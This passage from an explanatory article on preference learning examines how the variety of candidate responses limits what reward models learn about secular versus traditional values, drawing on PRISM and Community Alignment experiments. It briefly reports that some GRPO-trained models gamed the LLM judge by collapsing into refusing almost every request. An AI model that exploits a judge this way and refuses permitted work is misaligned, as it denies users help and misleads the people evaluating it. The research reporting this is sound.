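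If the few traditional replies in a dataset are also shorter than the secular ones, annotators who like long replies will tend to reject the traditional ones. A reward model may then learn to penalize religious content that nobody objected to. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers built five training sets with different correlations between two features and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each. Accuracy fell significantly on test examples that broke the correlation. No training set had a perfect correlation, so unlimited data would have solved the problem in principle.

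In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding what varies in a preference dataset. They train a small neural network to break the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, then use a language model to describe each feature in words. They call the features that vary within pairs the dataset's "measurable preferences", and use secular versus traditional values as their example.

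PRISM found that responses varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. On subjects such as abortion and religion, one response might give substantive information while another declined to answer. In the choice model, z is large for such a pair, whatever the value of d. An annotator with traditional values who picks the informative response has expressed a preference for getting an answer.

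Movva and colleagues then estimate how each feature affects people's choices, using a formula like the one above with z as the difference in length. Controlling for length does not remove every confounder. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in general. It could likewise learn to penalize traditional values if the only traditional candidate responses bring religion into prompts where it is irrelevant, such as requests for productivity tips.

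### The PRISM experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested what models can learn from different sets of candidate responses to the same prompts. They took the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and built three datasets. The first used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1. The second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models. The third used negatively correlated sampling, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses to a prompt together, following an instruction to represent diverse values.

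The researchers replaced the choices of PRISM's annotators with GPT-4o's. For each of the four poles, GPT-4o compared the four responses in pairs and either picked the one closer to that pole or called a tie. The response with the most points across its pairings became the chosen one, and the other three became the rejected ones. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.8 percent for the secular versus traditional axis and 78.3 percent for the other axis. It received half a point when either its answer or the human label, but not both, was a tie.

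They then adapted two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using prompt steering, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Prompt steering adds ten prompts and their chosen responses to the model's instructions without training it. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates four replies to a prompt, the judge scores each against a candidate from the dataset, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. DPO and GRPO started from the fine-tuned model.

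Finally, the judge compared each adapted model's replies to the test prompts with the original model's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge rated the adapted model's reply nearer the target pole, with ties counted as half. The table shows a selection of the 96 results, and the standard errors of those shown are between 0.004 and 0.013.

| Target pole | Method and model | Samples from one model | Samples from 21 models | Negatively correlated samples |
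|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering, 8B | 0.490 | 0.511 | 0.525 |
| Traditional | Supervised fine-tuning, 8B | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.696 |
| Traditional | DPO, 8B | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Traditional | DPO, 70B | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.816 |
| Traditional | GRPO, 8B | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.827 |
| Traditional | GRPO, 70B | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.794 |
| Secular-rational | DPO, 8B | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |
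| Secular-rational | GRPO, 70B | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.546 |
| Survival | Prompt steering, 8B | 0.401 | 0.494 | 0.428 |
| Survival | DPO, 8B | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |
| Survival | GRPO, 8B | 0.492 | 0.650 | 0.796 |
| Self-expression | DPO, 8B | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |

A win rate near 0.5 could mean that the adapted model won half the comparisons and lost half, or that nearly all were ties. The published standard errors can distinguish these cases because ties reduce the spread of the scores. For DPO on the 8B model with traditional values as the target, they imply that the judge saw a difference on only about 6 percent of the test prompts when the training candidates came from one model. The figure was about 13 percent with the 21 models' responses and about 63 percent with negatively correlated samples. In both of these cases, the adapted model was the more traditional one on nearly all the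 prompts where the judge saw a difference.

### Did the ordinary samples teach nothing?

Zhang and colleagues write that the methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary samples. This is nearly true for traditional values when the candidate responses come from a single model. Five of the six fine-tuned models, across DPO and GRPO, had win rates between 0.49 and 0.51. The exception was the 70B model trained with GRPO, at 0.616.

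The wording is too strong for the responses from PRISM's 21 models. Across the six fine-tuned models, win rates ranged from 0.53 to 0.59 for the traditional pole and from 0.60 to 0.65 for the survival pole. One result, 0.563 with a standard error of 0.007, is nine standard errors above 0.5, so chance cannot explain it. Pooling models evidently helped with the traditional and survival poles, which ordinary samples rarely reach, though the comparison of 21 newer models on everyday prompts gave little reason to expect this. PRISM's prompts cover more contested subjects, and its older models may have differed more from each other.

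Some of this learning may have had little to do with values. During GRPO, models trained toward the traditional or survival pole on ordinary samples tended to collapse into refusing requests. The judge must have scored refusals as nearer those poles than ordinary replies. The problem was worst with PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, and some models trained on them ended up answering "no" to almost everything. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ in willingness to answer, which may explain why, though these responses were also shorter to begin with.

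To prevent the collapse, the researchers raised the penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, by different amounts for different datasets. On the 8B model with survival as the target, the penalty was 0.4 for both kinds of ordinary samples and 0.1 for the negatively correlated ones. The lower penalty may explain part of the difference between 0.650 and 0.796. For the traditional pole, however, the one-model and negatively correlated data had the same penalty (0.1 on the 8B model and 0.05 on the 70B model), and the gap was still large.

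The paper's claim that negatively correlated sampling brings an improvement for every method and every pole also needs some qualification. This sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of pole, method and model. The exception was prompt steering of the 8B model toward survival, where it reached 0.428, below the 0.494 from the 21 models' responses. Both results were below 0.5, so the ten examples had moved the model the wrong way.

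The paper also reports win rates of around 70 to 90 percent for the models fine-tuned with negatively correlated samples. That range fits the results for the traditional and survival poles well, but the win rates for secular-rational values were between 55 and 70 percent. A model that already writes secular replies has little room to become more secular, and many of its comparisons with the original model end in a tie.

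### The judge as annotator

Zhang and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that their judge is only 86 percent accurate. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the trained models, so even if its labels misrepresent traditional values, the experiment still measures whether a model can learn the judge's preference from a given set of candidates. The models learned that preference far better from the negatively correlated samples than from the ordinary ones.

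This is a better defense of the negative result than of the positive one, because a model can achieve a high win rate by learning the judge's mistakes, as happened in the collapse into refusals. Separately, the researchers call their positive result comparatively weak because they tested only two axes.

The judge's choices should also be easier to learn from than a person's. It considered one axis at a time and ignored length, warmth and accuracy, so its β was large and its γ close to zero. It also applied the same standard to thousands of prompts. If a model cannot learn much from the judge's choices among ordinary samples, it should learn even less about values from people's choices among the same samples.

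A win rate of 0.812 shows that the negatively correlated candidates differed enough for the model to learn something from a judge that considers only one value. It does not estimate β for people, who may care very little about tradition when they ask for a headline about Miami.

People may also read carelessly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of the choice model in which an attention factor scales down the difference between two responses. The information in each comparison then falls with the square of attention, so an annotator who gives the differences half their proper weight has to make about four times as many comparisons to provide the same information. Low attention and a weak preference both make the annotator less responsive to the same difference, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

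Finally, each training run in the experiment had one judge with one fixed aim, and the researchers trained a separate model for each pole. A real dataset contains people with opposite preferences, so a model has to learn from it who prefers which kind of reply. Only tests with real annotators' choices can show whether a model learns this.

### Why learning depends on variation

Theoretical work on preference training helps explain the pattern in the win rates. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, study supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair. (Zhang is also the first author of the PRISM experiment.) Take every reply that the original model might generate, and ask how likely an annotator is to prefer it to another random reply from the same model. The expected win rate after fine-tuning is

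0.5 + 2V,

where V is the variance of that probability across the model's replies, averaged over prompts. If annotators like all the replies equally, V is zero and fine-tuning achieves nothing.

Suppose a share *q* of the model's replies is traditional, and an annotator always prefers a traditional reply to a secular one but is otherwise indifferent. The variance is then *q*(1 − *q*)/4, and the win rate is 0.5 + *q*(1 − *q*)/2. The win rate is 0.519 when *q* is 4 percent and peaks at 0.625 when half the replies are traditional.

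The annotator picks a traditional reply whenever the set of four candidates contains one, so the share of traditional replies among the chosen responses equals the coverage, *C*. A model that imitates the chosen responses perfectly has a win rate of 0.5 + (*C* − *q*)/2 against the original model, where *q* is the original model's share of traditional replies. If coverage is 15 percent, *q* is between about 4 and 15 percent, and the win rate is between 0.50 and 0.56. Raising coverage to 60 percent with the same *q* increases the win rate to between about 0.73 and 0.78.

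Supervised fine-tuning toward the traditional pole actually gave results of 0.495 and 0.502 with samples from one model, and 0.696 and 0.708 with negatively correlated samples. The agreement is rough, partly because the coverage figures come from everyday prompts and an average of 21 models. Still, coverage alone predicts most of the difference between the two kinds of samples. Zhang and Ranganath also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two other preference datasets, and supervised fine-tuning performed about as well as their formula predicted.

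DPO can go beyond imitation because it also trains the model to make rejected responses less likely, which may be why it reached 0.81, compared with 0.70 for fine-tuning. But it learns only from differences between the responses in each pair. If two responses are identical, any change to the model affects both equally and leaves the training objective unchanged.

Pairs that are merely similar can cause a different problem. DPO's objective can improve while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen answer when the chosen and rejected answers were similar in meaning. Those experiments are much simpler than training on PRISM, where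 the small model's 0.489 for traditional values is at most a slight move in the wrong direction.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because the model generates new replies during training and isn't limited to those in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods like DPO need data covering the whole range of possible responses to be sure of finding the best model, while reinforcement learning can manage with data covering only part of that range. This might help explain why GRPO was the only method to make clear progress toward the traditional pole with samples from one model, though it did so only on the 70B model.

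However, reinforcement learning needs variation in the model's own replies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies the language model is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly, because the scores can be in the right order and still be very close together. The proof assumes idealized training that uses exact calculations instead of samples, but the researchers found the same relationship in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

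GRPO compares each of four replies with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all four get the same score. If a model writes a traditional reply 4 percent of the time, 85 percent of its groups of four will be entirely secular. Fine-tuning on more varied candidates first makes traditional replies common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them. On the 8B model, GRPO raised the win rate for the traditional pole from 0.696 to 0.827 after fine-tuning on negatively correlated samples, but only from 0.495 to 0.512 after fine-tuning on samples from one model.

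## How to sample responses so that both ends appear

In the PRISM experiment, models learned little about traditional values from ordinary samples because few candidate sets contained both a traditional and a secular reply. A developer can try to get more such sets by drawing more samples or by changing how the model generates them. Zhang and colleagues quadrupled coverage of the traditional pole with a one-sentence change to the instruction.

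### Four replies in one pass

In ordinary sampling, a developer sends the same prompt to the model four times, independently. In negatively correlated sampling, the developer sends it once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a request to mark where each response begins. The instruction does not mention religion, tradition or either of the two axes.

A language model chooses each word on the basis of all the text before it. When it begins the second reply, that text includes the first reply and the request for diverse values, so another reply of the same kind has become less likely. In symbols, independent draws produce a set of four replies with probability

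p(y₁) · p(y₂) · p(y₃) · p(y₄),

while a single pass produces it with probability

p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · p(y₄ | y₁, y₂, y₃),

where the bar means "given that the model has already written". The table returns to the procrastinating user who asked to chat, and summarizes what GPT-4o wrote each way.

| Four independent draws | One pass, with a request for diverse values |
|---|---|
| "Of course!" Asks whether the user has a topic or just wants to talk | Agrees, because procrastination can be a sign that someone needs a break or company |
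| "Of course!" Asks what the user is putting off | Agrees, but proposes talking through the unfinished task |
| "Of course!" Adds that everyone procrastinates | Suggests five minutes of work, since chatting may be another way to delay |
| "Of course!" Adds that talking about the task may help | Agrees, because there is more to life than productivity |

Annotators can use the second set to show a preference for discipline or for rest, but none of its four replies mentions faith, family or authority. Their choice therefore reveals little about where they fall on the secular versus traditional axis. Zhang and colleagues consider such sets a strength of the method because they cover values that the two axes miss. Some models also followed the instruction only loosely. For example, all four of Qwen2.5 72B's replies were positive about the chat and differed mainly in how they justified the break.

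A determinantal point process is a more exact statistical tool for choosing varied sets. Given a pool of items and a measure of how similar each pair is, it selects a subset with a probability proportional to the determinant of the subset's similarity matrix. For two equally good replies with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². Two identical replies therefore never appear together, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 is about five times as likely as a pair with a similarity of 0.9. The measure would have to compare values and ignore wording. Otherwise, advice to join a support group and advice to keep a journal would count as very different replies to a grieving user. The process also selects only from replies that a model has already written, whereas the one-pass instruction makes the model write new ones.

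Averaged over the 21 models and the everyday prompts, the instruction raised coverage of the traditional pole from 15 to 60 percent and coverage of the survival pole from 30 to 53 percent. The increase alone does not prove that each reply was made to differ from the others in its set, because a general shift toward traditional replies could produce the same figure. Four independent draws, each with a 20 percent chance of being traditional, would also reach 60 percent coverage. The example sets are better evidence that the replies spread out. Even with the instruction, 40 percent of the sets had no traditional reply and 47 percent had no survival reply.

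### How many independent draws would do the same

If every prompt gives the same chance *p* of a traditional reply, *p* is about 4 percent, as calculated earlier. The number of draws needed for a coverage of *C* is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

which comes to 23 draws for 60 percent and 74 for 95 percent. For the survival pole, *p* is about 8.5 percent, so 9 draws would match the 53 percent and 34 would reach 95 percent.

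These numbers are a lower limit because prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a traditional reply. A grieving user may sometimes get a religious reply, while someone who asks about electronics for a five-year-old may never get a traditional one. The next table keeps coverage at 15 percent in four draws but assumes that only some prompts can produce a traditional reply.

| Share of prompts that can produce a traditional reply | Chance per draw on those prompts | Draws for 60% coverage | Draws for 95% coverage |
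|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% | 23 | 74 |
| 70% | 5.9% | 33 | impossible |
| 50% | 8.5% | impossible | impossible |

Any variation between prompts in the chance of a traditional reply raises the number of draws needed. The first few draws cover the prompts where such a reply is likely, leaving the prompts where it is least likely.

A model rarely rules out a sensible reply completely, but it can give the reply a probability that is effectively zero. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They took the possible next words at a point in a text, had the model complete each version, and used a judge to decide which completions made sense. A few sensible words had most of the probability. The other sensible words were scattered far down the ranking among words that led to nonsense, so raising the temperature shifted much of the probability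 to nonsense. The researchers also prove that these losses multiply over the length of a text. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Drawing more replies also creates a selection problem, because an annotator can't read 74 of them. Suppose a judge picks out the traditional replies from 23 draws and wrongly labels 5 percent of the secular ones as traditional. On average, the 23 draws contain about one traditional reply and about one mislabelled secular reply, so roughly half of the replies the judge picks would be secular.

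Asking for several replies at once avoids much of this because it doesn't rely on the model to behave randomly, which models do badly. *SimpleStrat*, which proposes its own sampling method, gives the example of a model that played "rock" 99 times out of 100 in rock, paper, scissors. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests seven ways to correct such habits by prompting. One prompt told the model how often it had given each answer (the digit 3, for instance, in 94.5 percent of 200 runs), and another had it simulate a random draw step by step. As the title indicates, the models could describe a distribution but not sample from it, and a model only needs to be able to describe the distribution to write a varied list.

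*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, however, found that simple changes to sampling or prompts did not restore variety in book reviews and code, and attributes this to the way developers align models. Those tasks differ greatly from advising a grieving user, but the fact that 40 percent of sets had no traditional reply is also consistent with prompting being only a partial remedy.

### Asking for a pole, a persona or a language

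A developer who cares about one value dimension can name it in the instruction to the model. Zhang and colleagues did this to prepare the replies for their survey. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for four answers of two or three sentences, each with a different perspective on a named dimension, then chose three by hand, one for each pole and one in between. They checked only 60 prompts this way and did not measure how often the instruction alone produced answers at both poles.

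Naming the axis works like stratified sampling, where researchers divide a population into groups and draw from each so that no group is missing by chance. *SimpleStrat* applies this idea to language models and reports up to five times better coverage on questions with many correct answers. But someone has to choose the groups beforehand. If every set contrasts secular with traditional replies, annotators can't show what they think about thrift or hospitality. The open request for "diverse values" can produce replies about those values, but it covers any particular axis less reliably.

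A developer might vary responses indirectly by giving the model a different persona for each reply, such as a retired teacher or a young engineer. The persona may change the vocabulary without changing the values, and a model given only a nationality or a religion may produce whatever it most strongly associates with that label. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn that models standing in for human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups.

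Zhang and colleagues suggested a related method, changing the language, after seeing the shift in Hindi. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. They asked models whether they agreed with statements about divisive social norms, such as whether it is fine to live with a friend of the opposite sex. They collected three answers to each question, in most conditions by varying the prompt, and scored how evenly the answers split between agreement and disagreement, from zero if they were always the same to one if they were as mixed as possible.

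| How the three prompts differed | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Wording, at a temperature of 1.3 | 0.128 | 0.056 |
| Random personas without cultural details | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| "English-speaking", "Chinese-speaking" or "Japanese-speaking" assistant, all in English | 0.172 | 0.086 |
| The same, each in its own language | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| With a name, birthplace and favourite food added, all in English | 0.245 | 0.170 |
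| The same, each in its own language | 0.247 | 0.222 |

Translating the prompt helped most when it gave little other cultural information, but in preliminary tests, translating a prompt with no cultural cue did not increase variety. For GPT-4o, giving a name, a birthplace and a favourite food in English worked almost as well as giving them in Chinese or Japanese.

These scores measure how much the answers vary, not whether any of them moved toward the traditional pole. A developer who wants traditional replies should choose languages likely to produce them. Japanese is unpromising because Japan is so secular, and Hindi looks better. The task was also multiple choice, which forces a model to take a side, whereas a model replying freely can avoid the subject.

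If only the traditional responses are translated, annotators may reject them because they sound stilted. Wang and colleagues also note that translation can lose cultural nuances. Putting every response through the same process would at least prevent the wording from revealing which end of the scale it represents.

### Lists, probabilities and dice

Other methods aim at variety in general. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several replies, usually five, together with the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for several jokes with probabilities gives something closer to the whole range it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one text at a time. Human raters also found the results more varied than those from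 a plain request for a list, with average scores on a scale from 1 to 4 rising from 2.07 to 2.39 for poems but only from 2.93 to 3.01 for jokes. Quality fell somewhat, more so in smaller models.

Later comparisons suggest that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested list prompts with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers when asked only for a list and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4 percent with only a list and 93.8 percent with probabilities. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues also found, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, that listing candidates in one pass, or writing them one after another with the earlier ones in view, gave more diverse results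 than independent draws.

Sampling replies according to the model's stated probabilities can also bring the secular lean back into a preference dataset, for example if the model gives a religious reply a probability of 0.02. The developer can instead request only replies with a probability below 0.10, an option that *Verbalized Sampling* provides. The resulting replies are unusual and could express traditional values, but they could also be unusual only in style, such as a reply written as a song.

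*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the random choices to a random number generator rather than the model. The model first lists the decisions that will shape a reply. For each decision, it lists several options and the generator picks one, which the model takes into account when listing options for the next decision. The model then writes a reply that fits all the picks. For the grieving user, one decision might be where comfort should come from, with faith, family, therapy and time as the options. Each reply would then have a one in four chance of drawing on faith, and a set of four would have a 68 percent chance of including at least one such reply. Drawing without replacement would guarantee one, provided the model had listed faith.

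Geng and colleagues compared this method with several others on real chat prompts, counting only replies that reached at least 95 percent of the average quality of ordinary samples. With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 replies from their method covered as many distinct kinds of answer as 256 from list prompting, about 23 matched 256 persona-based replies, and about 12 matched 256 from verbalized sampling. List prompting was the best of the older methods in this test, which the researchers attribute partly to careful tuning of the list length. Their measure of variety compares overall meaning, so four secular replies about four different subjects could score well.

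### Training models to vary

A developer could also train the model that generates the candidates to give more varied responses. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) builds training pairs from a pool of the model's own responses. It chooses the response that differs most from the others among those above a reward threshold, whereas standard practice would choose the one with the highest reward. It rejects the most typical response among those below a threshold. Training then proceeds as in DPO.

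The method can still select only from the replies in the pool. If 4 percent of replies to each prompt are traditional, a pool of 32 has a 73 percent chance of including at least one. If a prompt never produces a traditional reply, the method has none to select. A reward model that penalizes religious content would also push a traditional reply below the threshold, however unusual it was.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match whole distributions of answers. Its training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys and people's chat preferences. Each example is a description followed by many outputs from the same source, often the same person. The model learns to predict the outputs in random order. Since many outputs could come first, it does best by spreading its probability over all of them in the right proportions.

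One test of Spectrum Tuning used World Values Survey answers held out of training. The models predicted a respondent's answers from up to 21 earlier ones. The ordinary chat version of Gemma 3 12B ranked the right answer first 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent after Spectrum Tuning. The gap was much larger in the probability given to the person's actual answer. Based on the published losses, this was typically about 2 percent for the chat version, 22 percent for the base model and 26 percent for the spectrum-tuned model. The chat version was nearly as good at guessing the likeliest answer but gave the others almost no probability, which also keeps traditional replies out of candidate sets.

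A model that matched a population would produce traditional replies as often as that population does. If 30 percent of replies were traditional, four independent draws would include at least one traditional reply 76 percent of the time. The model would also rarely produce views that few people hold. However, Sorensen and colleagues tested survey answers, short texts and similar tasks, and did not measure values in replies to everyday requests.

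In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers train a specialist model on each community's texts and combine the specialists when a user asks a question. A specialist trained on a religious community's writing could supply responses that the general models lack, like the one dissenting model in the earlier pooling example. Sorensen also warns that variety alone is easy to achieve, since random words vary more than any set of haikus. A dataset needs varied replies that someone would want to receive.

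### Replies written by people

People who hold a value can write the replies themselves, as participants did for a few prompts in the exploratory study on Remesh. People have also written entire datasets. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAssistant, whose conversations people both wrote and rated, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. Neither dataset's writers were a representative sample, so the range of values again depends on who happened to take part.

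Handwritten replies differ from a model's in length, polish and spelling. If people write the traditional candidates and a model writes the secular ones, annotators may be choosing between a person's style and a machine's. A model could edit all the candidates to the same length and tone, but it might soften the traditional ones, so the original writers would have to approve the edits. Paid writers may also use a chatbot to write their replies, which would bring back the secular lean. In a later project, Zhang and colleagues removed annotators they suspected of using AI tools for their written feedback.

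### What a dataset for this axis needs

Economists and market researchers measure preferences with choice experiments, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers vary deliberately. This approach also suits preference datasets, because the researchers then know how the candidate responses differ before anyone chooses.

Sampling both ends of a value dimension starts with the choice of prompts. For each prompt in their survey, Zhang and colleagues generated replies along four value dimensions and looked for the one where the replies were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. The translations also omitted a few prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Choosing prompts this way increases the share of informative comparisons, but makes values seem more important in everyday chat than they are.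 Datasets should therefore keep some neutral prompts, and analysts should weight the results by how often people send each kind of request.

Each set should include both poles and a moderate reply. Many people probably prefer a moderate reply to either pole, although the choice model with the weight β assumes that a person who likes traditional replies always likes more traditional ones better. If these people see only the two poles, they will choose each about half the time and look as if they had no preference. If the set includes a moderate reply, they will choose it consistently, while people with no preference will spread their choices over all three. Zhang and colleagues cite survey research on the effects of middle options from 1980 and 2020.

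The candidates also need equal quality and length. Matching every set exactly is difficult, but over many prompts, replies from each pole can be the longer, warmer or more detailed ones equally often. Values and polish are then almost uncorrelated, so the choice model's weights for them can be estimated separately. Familiarity needs to be balanced too, because annotators tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this typicality bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. A traditional reply may lose only because it is unusual for a model.

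People who hold the values should then check the replies at each end. An LLM judge can tell which of two replies is more traditional, but a reply can count as traditional without being what a religious person would want. Researchers could ask devout people whether they would be glad to receive the traditional reply, and ask secular people the same about the secular one. A stricter test would mix the model's replies with some written by members of each group. If other members of that group can pick out the model's replies more often than chance, the replies are not yet good enough.

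Several annotators should see the same set of candidate responses. If each person sees different candidates, a difference between two people's choices may come from the candidates rather than the people. Having more annotators also makes the estimate more precise. If seven out of ten choose the secular reply, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent. If 70 out of 100 choose it, the range is about 60 to 78 percent.

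Each person should also make many choices, because detecting a mild preference in one person takes about 64 comparisons between the poles, by the earlier estimate. Repeating a few of the sets later, in a different order, would show how consistent each person is, and therefore how much of the variation between people is noise.

### Caricature and forced contrasts

A model asked to write a traditional reply may write a sermon. This raises coverage because a sermon is easy to recognize as traditional, but few believers want one when they ask for help with a wedding toast. Suppose, in the choice model, that someone has a mild preference for traditional replies, with β = 0.5. The traditional candidate is one unit more traditional than the secular one, but it is so heavy-handed that it loses a full point on everything else combined. The chance that this person chooses it is σ(0.5 − 1), or 38 percent.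 An analyst who ignores quality will count them as secular because they choose the secular reply most of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' examples contain traces of this. One of Llama 3.3 70B's replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", whereas a person would usually express that value without announcing it. The habit can carry over to an adapted model. After prompt steering toward the secular pole with negatively correlated examples, the 8B model twice called itself a "critical thinker" in an answer about organic food. When the researchers later used the method to collect human choices, they told the model to omit openings such as "As a X" and to make each reply stand on its own.

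Even without caricature, putting both poles in every set could exaggerate how much people disagree. Suppose two people have mild, opposite preferences, with β = 0.5 and β = −0.5. If the two replies are one unit apart on the axis, they choose differently 53 percent of the time, barely more than if both chose at random. If the replies are five units apart, they choose differently 86 percent of the time. A researcher who reported only how often they disagreed could therefore make the same two people look almost alike or sharply divided. Reporting β avoids this because it measures the strength of a preference per unit of distance. Estimating it, however, requires pairs of replies at several distances.

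Many people also seem to prefer a reply written for neither pole. In the main survey, each set contained the three prepared replies and a fourth, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote without any instruction about values. Participants chose it 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. This reply usually leaned secular or toward self-expression, so some participants may have chosen it for its values. Others may have found it the most useful answer.

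This is a good reason to include an ordinary reply, but a weak one for using only ordinary samples, because annotators can't show any disagreement if no reply is traditional. When a set includes both poles and an ordinary reply, people can also show that the contrast doesn't matter to them. Zhang and colleagues used this design for the opening turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, the dataset they built with the method. Annotators chose among three negatively correlated replies and one ordinary one.

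## Whether existing datasets reveal differences between people

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset to provide candidate responses that differ in their values and enough choices from each annotator to tell people apart, both of which earlier preference datasets lacked. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in a language other than English. One team that has since searched it for differences between individuals found none that helped predict people's choices, while another found a few.

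### The design of Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. After a training phase, the annotators held conversations of two to four turns and picked the best of four responses in each turn. Some opening prompts came from a prepared list, and the annotators wrote the rest and all later prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons. Negatively correlated sampling produced all the responses except the fourth in each opening turn, which was an ordinary response.

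The prepared list makes it possible to compare people directly. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same four responses, whereas each prompt in HH and PRISM has only one annotator. The shared prompts account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11 percent of the total.

The prepared prompts are less useful for the secular versus traditional axis than their number suggests, because the instructions for generating them excluded politics and human rights, which ruled out many questions on which people's values openly conflict. Annotators could raise religion or family in their own prompts, and Movva and colleagues report that they were instructed, like PRISM's annotators, to start conversations guided by values. But a prompt that an annotator wrote usually has no other annotator, so the subjects most likely to divide people tend to come up in conversations that only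 one person judged.

For 44 percent of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in their own words. These explanations are a second source of evidence about values, and researchers could check them against the choices.

### A shared part and a personal part

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to know who is choosing. They start from an existing reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding. The reward that person *u* gets from response *y* is then

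reward(u, y) = e(y) · (s + p(u)).

Here e(y) is the embedding, s is a list of weights that everyone shares, and p(u) is how the person's weights differ from the shared ones. The dot means multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. If someone values brevity more than most people, p(u) gives extra weight to whatever in the embedding tracks brevity.

A few dozen choices are too few to estimate a person's 4,096 personal weights, so the method looks for a small number of directions along which people in the dataset differ, from one to 20 in these tests, and estimates only each person's position along each direction. Positions can be negative, so one person can reward what another penalizes. The method fits the shared and personal parts together, using the Bradley-Terry model and a penalty that keeps both parts small. The researchers then set every personal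 part to zero and checked how well the shared part alone predicted choices held out of training.

The test used 200 people from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median person had 225 pairs, or about 75 choices, since choosing one response out of four produces three pairs. The personal part changed prediction accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The shared part predicted about 67 percent of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for the original reward model, and it worked equally well for people who had contributed nothing to the training.

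A method that cannot find personal differences could also produce such a result. To rule this out, Eldagla and colleagues created data with known differences. They invented 60 personas, each of whom liked some features of a response and disliked others, and had all of them judge the same pool of responses. They also altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of real annotators appeared to have opposite preferences. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each approach predicted correctly.

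| Data | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 67 | 67 |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57 | 54 |
| PRISM, two opposed groups planted | 57 | 88 |
| Invented personas | 52 | 91 |

The researchers also kept the shared part fixed and fitted a personal part for 60 new people from Community Alignment. With five pairs per person, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared part alone, because the personal part fitted noise. With 50 pairs, it was still half a point lower.

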